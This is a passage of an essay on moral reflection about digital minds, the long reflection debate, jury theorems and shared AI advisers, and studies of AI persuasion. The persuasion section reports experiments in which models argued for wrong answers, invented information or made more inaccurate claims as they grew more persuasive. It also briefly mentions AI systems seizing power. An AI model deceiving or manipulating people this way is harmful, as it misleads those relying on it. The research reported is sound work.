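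If moral realism is false, morality is more closely tied to motivation, but people are less likely to agree about it. If each person's standard is the view they would hold after ideal reflection, people would agree only if reflection led them to the same view, and they could differ in how much they trusted their intuitions or how far they were willing to move from their starting point. Even two people who ended up as classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness, would need to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of physical structure produce them most efficiently.

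This is a strong argument against expecting people to agree on the best possible future. It is a weaker argument against the premise that better reasoning improves values, which requires only that people's values get better on average. People with different theories of wellbeing might never agree on the ideal digital mind, but nearly all of those theories imply that a digital mind in agony is bad. Reflection could therefore prevent much of the worst treatment of digital minds even if people never agreed on what is ideal.

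The argument from motivation is more troubling. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish wanting to do particular things that happen to be good from wanting to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call the second attitude a desire to do good *de dicto*. An activist who campaigns for digital minds might learn that her time would do far more good elsewhere. If she wants only to help digital minds, she has no reason to change course, whereas a desire to do whatever is best would give her a reason both to change and to keep examining her values.

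MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today lack this motivation. They think many would find the idea confusing, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or see their idealised self as an alien creature whose advice they didn't want to follow. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, but rarely ask whether it is wrong. Even good arguments may not help if they take too long to absorb, as an argument about online privacy would for a Sumerian priest. These observations are plausible, but MacAskill and Moorhouse cite no survey or experiment that measures how common this lack of motivation is.

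Great wealth might make up for a weak desire to do good. A person who already has everything they want for themselves gains little from buying more, so even a slight wish to do good could direct most of their spending. Billionaires' giving so far is discouraging. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. People who could live for thousands of years or make copies of themselves would also find many more ways to spend money on themselves.

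### How far trade can replace agreement

A society may not need everyone to care about digital minds if those who do can pay the others to treat them well. Suppose a minority who care have 5 of the society's 100 units of wealth, and a majority who don't care have the other 95. If treating every digital mind humanely would cost the majority 1 unit, the minority could pay for it and have 4 left. If it would cost 20 units, the minority could pay for at most a quarter of it.

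*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues, from the point of view of people who want to reduce suffering, that groups competing for power may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could make such bargains much easier, because it could find them, negotiate them with little effort and enforce them.

How much a group gains from bargaining depends on what the others want. People who value pleasure and people who value wisdom might agree to create digital minds that are both blissful and wise. A group that wants a pleasant life in the Milky Way could leave the other galaxies to a group that wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs. But if two groups each want every available computer to run their own favoured kind of mind, neither can give up much without losing what it values. MacAskill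 and Moorhouse compare such groups to people who agree that worship matters most but disagree about which god to worship. Either side could strike a better bargain with someone who mostly cares about the environment than with the other side.

Trade also makes threats possible. Once an owner knows that the minority will pay to prevent suffering, he can threaten to create a million suffering minds unless it hands over its wealth. If it refuses and he carries out the threat, the digital minds are worse off than if nobody had cared about them. On moral views that give suffering much more weight than happiness, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the good in the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied the problem closely, and that few people write about it publicly because discussion might make threats more likely.

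Trade therefore reduces the number of people who need good values, but not to zero. Trade fails if power is so concentrated that nobody with resources cares about digital minds, or if a majority bans what the minority wants to buy. The minority also has to know which programs can suffer, or it will spend its money protecting the wrong ones. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. Arguments like those in the essay persuaded him to raise this to about 10%, and he lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis.

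### Aiming for a good method instead of the right values

Someone who doesn't know the right values can still try to improve the way people look for them. MacAskill took this approach in interviews excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). He wanted society to commit only to things that seem good on almost any view, such as better knowledge of the world, a greater capacity for empathy and more time to think, and not to any particular moral method. He also thought it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. In his view, they could supply arguments, but people should keep the final judgement, at least for a long time.

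A good method for revising values may be easier to reach than a good set of values, because the method can correct itself. If a society locks in its values, it also locks in any mistakes, such as a wrong view of how much digital minds matter morally. A sound method can lead societies that start with many different mistakes to roughly the same values, but only if it corrects errors faster than it introduces new ones.

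To see what a slight bias would do, let 100 be the weight that a digital mind's suffering ought to have, and suppose a society starts by giving it 40, so that the gap is 60. In each generation, reflection closes a fifth of the gap, while AI advisers trained by the companies that own the digital minds widen it by 2 points. If c is the share of the gap that reflection closes and b is the bias, then

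next gap = (1 − c) × gap + b

and the gap eventually settles at b ÷ c. With these numbers it settles at 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10. The society ends up giving digital minds a weight of 90, which is far better than 40. A society that started at 95 would also drift to 90, so its reflection would do slight harm.

If the biased advisers also make people worse at noticing mistakes, reflection might close only a fiftieth of the gap in each generation. The direct bias would still be 2 points, but the gap would grow towards 2 ÷ 0.02 = 100, and digital minds would end up counting for nothing. The safety of a slightly biased method therefore depends mostly on whether the bias weakens the society's ability to correct it. For example, a company that favours its own interests in public debate does limited harm as long as others can answer it, but much more if it also trains the advisers that everyone uses to check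 its claims.

Some biases in a method of reasoning would be almost impossible to notice using that method. If a society reconsiders its treatment of a group only when the group complains, it will never reconsider its treatment of minds designed not to complain, however long it reflects.

The calculation also assumes there is a right weight to approach. An anti-realist might say the right weight is whatever the society's own method would eventually produce, but then a method corrupted by the companies would be correct by definition. The anti-realist could avoid this by accepting only a method that people would still endorse if they knew how it came about. Many would presumably stop trusting the advisers once they learned who had trained them.

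### The long reflection and its critics

The most ambitious version of this approach is the long reflection, a period in which humanity works out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low and stable level, then reflect, perhaps for centuries, and only then set out to achieve its potential. In the interviews, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and on another occasion a period of perhaps a million years. Since humanity might last billions of years, he compared spending 10,000 of them on reflection to the few minutes a person should at least spend thinking before choosing a career.

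The proposal is appealing when applied to digital minds. A society that postponed filling other star systems with them would have time to find out what they feel and to debate what it owed them, and the delay would take up a tiny fraction of its future.

The economist Robin Hanson rejects the idea in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that large changes seldom come from a single decision. More often, many small choices add up over a few decades to a change that is extremely hard to reverse. A society might never vote to depend on digital minds, for instance, but could become unable to stop using them if each firm replaced a few workers with them every year. To prevent every such change for centuries, an authority would have to supervise ordinary life far more closely than it would to prevent a nuclear war. Hanson thinks this authority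 would amount to a world government.

He also doubts that the period of reflection would end. People who grew up in a static world of debate would come to think it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, any small group could block it, and the period might last forever.

Felix Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that to make the world safe enough for a long reflection, humanity might first have to create a global government or alter human nature, even though the reflection is supposed to decide whether to do such things. He considers a case in which people could reach the reflection only by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems. That society's philosophers might defend this treatment of digital minds for the same reason Aristotle defended slavery, because their way of life depended on it. Stocker also expects someone to break the agreement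 to wait. If the first group to settle the galaxy gains an enormous prize, each group has a reason to leave before the others, and only authoritarian institutions could hold them all back.

Ord has a partial reply on enforcement. He favours only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He doesn't want the world to become one large country, which he thinks could increase the danger of totalitarianism. He also asks for confidence only in the broad shape of humanity's aims before each irreversible step, which is much less than a complete moral theory. But these minimal rules are meant to prevent catastrophes. They would not stop thousands of firms from gradually making a society dependent on digital minds, so they don't answer Hanson's objection about small changes.

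Another possible reply is that the reflection could be short. Stocker considers a computer powerful enough to complete the enquiry in a few days, leaving rivals little time to cheat. He answers that people would still have to build it, and could make irreversible mistakes while doing so.

A world that had agreed to wait might also produce worse ideas. MacAskill admires the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of great philosophical diversity in ancient China. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) points out that this period is also known as the Warring States period, and that Renaissance Italy was likewise intellectually fertile, politically divided and constantly at war. If competition between states made those ideas possible, a central authority that kept the peace for 10,000 years might produce less reflection than it hoped. The post doesn't claim that division always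 leads to diverse values, and it allows that there may be other sources. A defender of waiting could add that schools of thought can compete without armies. Universities and political parties compete peacefully within many countries, although a government whose authority depended on the debate continuing might put pressure on all of them.

The philosopher Lukas Gloor raises a different objection, in an article that MichaelA also quotes. He argues that if thoughtful, modest and compassionate people are in charge of the future, most of the worst outcomes have already been avoided. The danger to digital minds comes mainly from futures in which such people never gain control, and a plan for what they should do with control doesn't reduce that danger.

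MacAskill now treats the long reflection as only one possible form of viatopia. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) asks what would put humanity in a good position to find its way. The version on Forethought's website compares humanity to a teenager who gets a good education before knowing what career to choose. This broader approach does not require the world to pause for centuries, but it leaves open who would protect the conditions for reflection.

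More limited delays are easier to defend. Hanson himself accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for limited times. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that new laws on AI rights and space should expire unless legislators renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, is a precedent. Its founders began with interim agreements, opened negotiations on permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later.

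An expiry date reverses the effect of the veto that worries Hanson, because a small group could block the renewal of a pause but could not make the pause permanent. But a temporary law can change who decides on its renewal. If a legislature gives digital minds the vote for 20 years and their numbers grow quickly, they may hold a majority when the law expires. If it leaves them as property instead, the companies that own them may by then be rich enough to block any change.

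### A well-informed society that does not care

The hardest case for the premise is a society that makes no mistakes about facts or logic but is indifferent to the suffering of digital minds. Its scientists have established that digital minds suffer, and its citizens accept the evidence and know what their own values imply. They value their comfort and their families, and they see no reason to pay more for anything to reduce that suffering.

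A moral realist can say that these people are wrong about what matters. Even if that is true, they could hear every argument, find no flaw, and remain unmoved. An anti-realist may not even be able to say that they are mistaken, if their idealised selves would be equally indifferent. Better reasoning might make matters worse, because a society that knows exactly what digital minds feel can also work out how hard to drive them. Williams asks what Genghis Khan would have done with nuclear missiles, in a similar warning about technical knowledge without moral wisdom.

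Self-interest sometimes leads people to do good, as when a baker feeds strangers to earn a living. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether self-interest could also make the future as a whole go well, and conclude that its link to doing good is too weak. Bakers have a reason to please their customers, who can go elsewhere, but the owners of digital minds have no such reason to treat those minds well, and might profit from creating minds whose lives were bad.

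Few real societies are completely indifferent to others, and even slight concern can do much good when people reason well. People who care a little about suffering and learn that an easy change to their software would prevent much of it will probably make the change. So the premise is most plausible for societies that already care at least somewhat about others, including others unlike themselves. Where that concern is missing, reasoning alone may not create it. But moral reflection in the wider sense includes experience as well as argument, and someone who has worked beside a digital mind for years may come to care about it without being persuaded by an argument.

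An indifferent society could still have a selfish reason to treat some digital minds well. Forethought suggests that giving AI systems welfare rights and payment for their work would reduce their incentive to seize power. But this reason applies only to minds that could become dangerous, so a society that reasoned well and cared about nobody else would make its digital minds harmless instead of making them happy.

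## Why groups judge better or worse than their members, and what a shared AI adviser changes

When a legislature votes on the rights of digital minds, its decision can be much more accurate than its members' separate opinions, or less accurate. This depends on how much each member knows and how often members make the same mistakes, and AI advice can change both.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. A group chooses between two options by majority vote, and exactly one option is correct. In the modern version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem has two conditions:

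- Competence: every member has the same probability of voting correctly, and it is greater than one half.
- Independence: learning that some members voted correctly does not change the probability that another did.

If both conditions hold, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

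The theorem works because independent mistakes tend to be outvoted. If three members are each right 55% of the time, all three are right 16.6% of the time and exactly two are right 40.8% of the time, so the majority is right about 57.5% of the time. With 101 such members, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001, about 99.9%. The largest group needs 501 correct votes and gets about 551 on average. Chance usually moves the count by about 16 votes, so the total very rarely falls below 501.

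The theorem assumes that one answer is correct. A sceptic about moral facts may deny this when the question is whether digital minds deserve rights, but the theorem doesn't require moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a standard people constructed together would be enough, as long as it existed before the vote.

### One adviser for everyone

Now suppose an AI adviser is right 90% of the time and every member votes as it recommends. Each member's accuracy rises from 55% to 90%, and the accuracy of the group of 101 rises from 84% to 90%. But the accuracy of the group of 1,001 falls from 99.9% to 90%, because its members now all make the same mistakes and can't outvote each other's errors. In this example, any group with more than about 160 members does better without the adviser.

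The members still have a reason to follow the shared adviser, since it makes each of them more accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) attributes a similar result to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who studied decision-makers that all use the same scoring algorithm. In its summary, what looks best to each user conflicts with what is best for society, because users of a shared algorithm fail together.

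If the members are right only 45% of the time, the theorem implies that larger groups are less accurate. The majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 less than 0.1% of the time. Following an adviser that is right 90% of the time would then make both groups far more accurate. People can do worse than chance on a particular kind of question when the evidence is misleading, for example when a lying witness seems honest.

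People follow advice on some questions and not on others. Theorists model this with an "opinion leader" whom each member copies with some probability and otherwise ignores. The figures below again assume that members are right 55% of the time on their own and the adviser 90%.

| Probability that a member copies the adviser | Accuracy of 101 members | Accuracy of 1,001 members |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 84% | 99.9% |
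| 5% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% | 94% |
| 20% | 91% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

The larger group loses almost all its advantage when members copy the adviser only a fifth of the time. If the adviser is wrong, a member who copies it with probability π votes correctly with probability (1 − π) × 0.55. That is above one half only if π is less than 1/11, or about 9%. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, gives a general version of this limit. If Δp is the margin by which members are on average more likely to choose the correct option than any other, a very large group is sure to succeed as long as

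π < Δp ÷ (1 + Δp)

Here Δp is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, which again gives 1/11.

The group could avoid this loss by counting the adviser's answer separately. When judgements are independent, the best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of being right, so the adviser should count for

ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 11 votes

If the members vote without seeing the advice and a clerk then adds 11 votes for the adviser's choice, the group of 101 is right about 93% of the time, and the group of 1,001 is right slightly more often than it would be without an adviser. The advice makes the group less accurate only when it replaces the members' own judgements.

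### When people already make the same mistakes

Real groups rarely match Condorcet's group of 1,001. A secret ballot keeps one vote from influencing another, but voters still read the same news and use the same concepts, so the same evidence can mislead many of them at once.

Suppose the evidence on AI policy points to the right answer on three-quarters of questions and to the wrong answer on the rest. Each voter is right 60% of the time on the first group of questions and 40% of the time on the second. The average voter is still right 55% of the time overall, but a majority vote of 1,001 people is now right only about 75% of the time, because the majority is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading. Adding a million voters would not help. An adviser that is right 90% of the time would considerably improve this group's decisions, even if everyone copied it.

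Data on human judgement suggest that shared mistakes are common. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three people labelling images were all wrong about the same item 39 times as often as independent judges of the same accuracy would have been. The ratio was 2.7 both for people identifying emotions in short clips and for people forecasting world events. Forecasters with the same training were no more likely to err together than those with different training. But members of the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. The teams may not have formed at random, so something other than the shared forecasts could explain the difference.

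Some of these joint mistakes may happen because the questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independent, because two people who both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will often agree without influencing each other. In a single vote, the majority is wrong whatever the cause. But the cause affects whether an AI system's advice will help, because the system may also get the hard questions wrong.

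Even a weak correlation can undermine the theorem's guarantee. Karge shows that when the opinion leader is exactly as accurate as the members, the correlation between two members' votes equals π², so the limit of 1/11 in the example corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.8%. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 10% to 30%, according to earlier research that Spiro (2026) cites in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Forecasters give probabilities instead of votes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. The fall from 99.9% to 90% therefore shows what a shared adviser could do to an unusually independent group, but it is a poor estimate of the effect on most existing groups.

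### Asking several AI systems

People could try to restore independence by consulting different AI systems. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 94% of the time, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. They also show that such a panel will often look divided even when its majority is right. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. A user might mistake this normal disagreement for a sign that nobody knows the answer. If the systems share their mistakes, they may instead all agree on a wrong answer, and the user can't tell from their agreement whether they are right.

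Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Three different companies had developed these models, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. A common formula for the number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

By this formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a similar figure of about 1.4 for ten copies of a single model. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone at 70.2%. Companies have since replaced the models in Spiro's study, and newer ones may have different errors in common.

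Spiro found no clear sign that these errors had spread to people. On 179 questions open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved in the same direction as the models' answers, but this was because both moved towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also measured the change just a few months after ChatGPT's release, among forecasters who were much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

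### The value of different approaches

People who approach a problem differently are less likely to make the same mistakes. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page used a simulation to test whether this could matter more than individual ability. Each problem solver searches for a high number on a large ring of random numbers. It follows a fixed rule, such as checking the numbers 2, 5 and 11 places ahead, and stops when none of them is higher. In a group, each member continues from where another got stuck. Groups chosen at random tended to find higher numbers than groups of the best individual solvers, whose rules were more alike and so got stuck in the same places.

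Hong and Page also proved a theorem to support the result. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has little content. Its assumptions guarantee that whenever one solver gets stuck short of the best answer, some other solver can improve on it. They also make the best solvers, in effect, copies of one individual, so a varied group's win is unsurprising. Thompson attributed the simulation's result to randomness, a familiar way to keep a computer search from getting stuck, and denied that the result shows anything about diversity among people.

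Her criticism undermines the general claim that diversity beats ability. A patient with a rare cancer should still prefer five oncologists to five people chosen at random. But the theorem's comparison with a group of copies, though unrealistic for human experts, is quite realistic for AI. A ministry that puts the same question to ten agents running on one model has something close to Hong and Page's group of identical solvers.

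Variety also matters over time, because a community can abandon a good idea too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In the model, scientists choose between an established treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each tries whichever treatment seems more promising, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they communicate with. If everyone sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck can convince them all to drop the new treatment, and nobody collects the data that would show the mistake. With fewer connections, some scientists keep testing it. The community takes longer to agree but is more likely to agree on the better treatment.

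Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) found that this benefit of less communication appears only when the problem is difficult, such as when the treatments are nearly equal and the scientists have little data. On easier problems, more communication speeds up agreement with little loss of accuracy. An AI adviser that told every laboratory at once which treatment looked best would therefore be most dangerous in a new field with small studies.

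Communication often helps groups outside such models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment by Navajas and colleagues (2018) in which one-minute discussions in small groups made the groups' combined answers more accurate than independent ones. It also cites a 2019 finding that social influence increased accuracy and reduced polarisation. Discussion makes people's views more alike, but it also gives each person new evidence and arguments. Someone who copies an AI system's answer may not learn the evidence or arguments for it.

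### Whether language models narrow the range of ideas

Yang and colleagues argue that AI is already making ideas more alike, but evidence from a large study of model responses is more mixed. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, including events and public figures from 12 countries, wording the request 200 different ways for each topic. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning.

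The diversity score is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the actual mixture. If a model made two claims equally often, its score would be 2. If it made one of them 90% of the time and the other 10%, its score would be about 1.4. This prevents a model from scoring well by mentioning many unusual claims once each while repeating the same few almost every time.

Diversity rose across successive generations in three of the four model families. GPT-5 had the highest average diversity score of any AI system, 2,621. But the top 40 results of a simple Google search scored 3,110, about 19% more, and the method probably understated the diversity of search. Models that consulted web pages before answering were considerably more diverse than models that relied on their training. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of the same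 text.

The models also drew more on English-language knowledge than on local-language knowledge. Their claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one for five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues compared, and matched the local-language one significantly better for none. A legislator who asks in English about another country's history may therefore get an answer that people in that country would find incomplete.

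The study measured variety, not truth, so some of the variety in search results may consist of errors. It also didn't measure what readers come to believe. A good AI answer might present more views to someone who used to read only the first search result, but fewer to someone who used to compare ten websites. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that even a correct answer can narrow a reader's understanding if a system always gives the same explanation when several are valid. This may do no harm in a vote, but it could harm a scientific field that needs someone to try an unpopular approach.

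### What happens when people use the advice

An experiment on lung cancer diagnosis shows that a shared adviser can make people's mistakes less alike. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, randomly assigned 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital to four groups. The groups had AI assistance either in a short workshop, while classifying 30 scans as benign or malignant, in both phases, or in neither. The researchers then combined the trainees' answers into simulated committees of three that decided by majority vote. They also calculated how accurate each committee would have been if its members' errors had been independent.

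| AI assistance | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Loss from shared errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 5.1 points |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 6.4 points |
| While diagnosing only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 2.0 points |

Without AI, the trainees often misread the same scans, so a committee was hardly better than one person. AI assistance during diagnosis corrected many of these shared errors, and the trainees still rejected the AI's classification about two-thirds of the time when it was wrong. As a result, committees with help in both the workshop and diagnosis were more accurate than the AI system alone, which classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. Help in the workshop alone improved individual accuracy but slightly increased the loss from shared errors, possibly because trainees had learned the same way of reading a scan.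 However, the committees had only three members, and a large group has much more independent knowledge to lose.

Keeping judgements separate may work better still. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI system's answer breaks the tie. The researchers reconstructed this procedure from more than 41,000 recorded decisions in ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving one person AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

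The main reason was that people seldom changed their minds. When correct AI advice contradicted a person's initial judgement, they accepted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI system 71% of the time. The procedure did worse than ordinary advice when the AI system was wrong, but the system was right in 77% of cases. The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and some of the gain may also come from having that extra person. Compared with AI systems that explained their advice, the procedure did worse only on fake hotel reviews, which people could identify barely better than chance. This fits Condorcet's competence condition, since an independent opinion from someone who is guessing is worth little.

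Advice can also mislead an individual who counts the same evidence twice. A doctor might suspect cancer from a shadow on a scan and become more certain when an AI system agrees, although the system relied on the same shadow. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this mistake and finds that a stronger system can reduce accuracy when the person and the system share most of their evidence. In its experiment, the overlap was fairly small and AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. This happened even though participants gave the advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

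### When advice helps individuals and harms the group

AI advice is most likely to make individuals more accurate but the group less accurate when three conditions hold. First, the members have some knowledge of their own and would make different mistakes without the advice. Second, the group is large enough for its members' combined judgement, without the advice, to be better than the adviser's. Third, many members copy the same adviser, or advisers with similar errors, before anyone combines their opinions.

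A small committee of novices rarely meets these conditions, so it usually has more to gain than to lose from good advice. A large electorate has enough members, but they often don't judge independently. Scientists who approach a problem in different ways, or forecasters with separate sources, have much more to lose. Their independence may also decline if they stop learning enough to judge for themselves, or if AI systems learn increasingly from text that other AI systems wrote.

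The effect also depends on how separate groups' decisions combine. Suppose ten countries must each decide how to treat digital minds, and each relies on an adviser that is right 90% of the time. If they use independent advisers, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, and a country that chose well can serve as an example to the others. If they share one adviser, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten, and they may then have no better policy to learn from.

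If any single mistake would be disastrous, sharing one adviser is safer. Ten AI developers whose independent advisers are each right 90% of the time about whether a new system is safe to release would all be right only about 35% of the time, compared with 90% if they shared one such adviser.

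## AI persuasion, manipulation and flattery

When many people use the same AI adviser, the group can become less accurate even if everyone involved wants the right answer. Some people instead want to win a vote or sell a product, and will use persuasive AI whether or not their claims are true.

### Asymmetric persuasion

Persuasion is asymmetric if it works better for true claims than for false ones. In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden wants an AI system's ability to persuade people of true claims to be high relative to its ability to persuade them of any claim, true or false, since people are usually better off believing what is true.

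Suppose two campaigns use AI to talk to voters about a bill on rights for AI systems. One makes a true claim about whether such systems can suffer, and the other denies it. If a conversation with either campaign moves a voter's belief by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the campaign that holds more conversations will have more influence. What a society believes then depends on who has more computing power, users or money to reach people. If the false campaign moves voters by only 4 points, it has to hold two and a half times as many conversations to match the true campaign's influence.

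Developers may not get this asymmetry by default. Finnveden points out that it is easier to measure whether a system has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true, so training on measurable success will tend to favour persuasion of any kind. In 2024 he cited a test in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones, but later experiments are less reassuring.

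### What makes AI systems persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, averaged across versions of the AI. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

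Model size affected persuasiveness less than many people had feared. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

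The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, but would still have to find people willing to talk to it.

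In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford takes a hopeful view of such results because the models persuade mostly through civility and evidence. That is good news only if the evidence is accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to supply information, the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

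The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A system that produces as many relevant facts as possible probably makes more mistakes as a result. If so, developers could make persuasive systems more accurate without making them much less persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

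| Persuader | Average change in agreement |
|---|---:|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but the AI was still more persuasive. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver, and in a slower medium it might be no more convincing than a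 good debater.

AI also did better in the fourth experiment, which involved real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. When researchers recontacted participants in the 2026 experiments, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. If the AI's effect had kept fading at the rate seen in the first month of the 2025 experiments, almost none of it would have remained after ten months, so a small part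 of the change in opinion may last much longer than the rest.

### Whether truth has an advantage

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI and human persuaders could steer people toward right or wrong answers on quiz questions with verifiable answers. Participants earned money for correct answers. On each question a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person offered a bonus for success, argued for the right answer or the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects in both directions.

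Whether truth had an advantage here depends on the measure. Claude's deceptive arguments lowered people's accuracy by 15 percentage points, while its honest arguments raised it by only 12. But people who are already right 70% of the time can gain at most 30 points, while they can lose 70. Honest arguments reduced the mistakes people would otherwise have made by about 41%, and deceptive arguments reduced their correct answers by about 22%. Truth did considerably better on that measure, probably because people already knew something about the questions. Such knowledge will protect them less on a new question, such as whether a machine can suffer.

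Conspiracy theories are a harder test, since many believers have already rejected the official account. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that short conversations with an AI system could durably reduce belief in them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same approach within days of two shootings, the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points more among people who discussed their theory with the AI than among those who discussed something unrelated. Talking to the AI also reduced belief more than a list of the known facts did.

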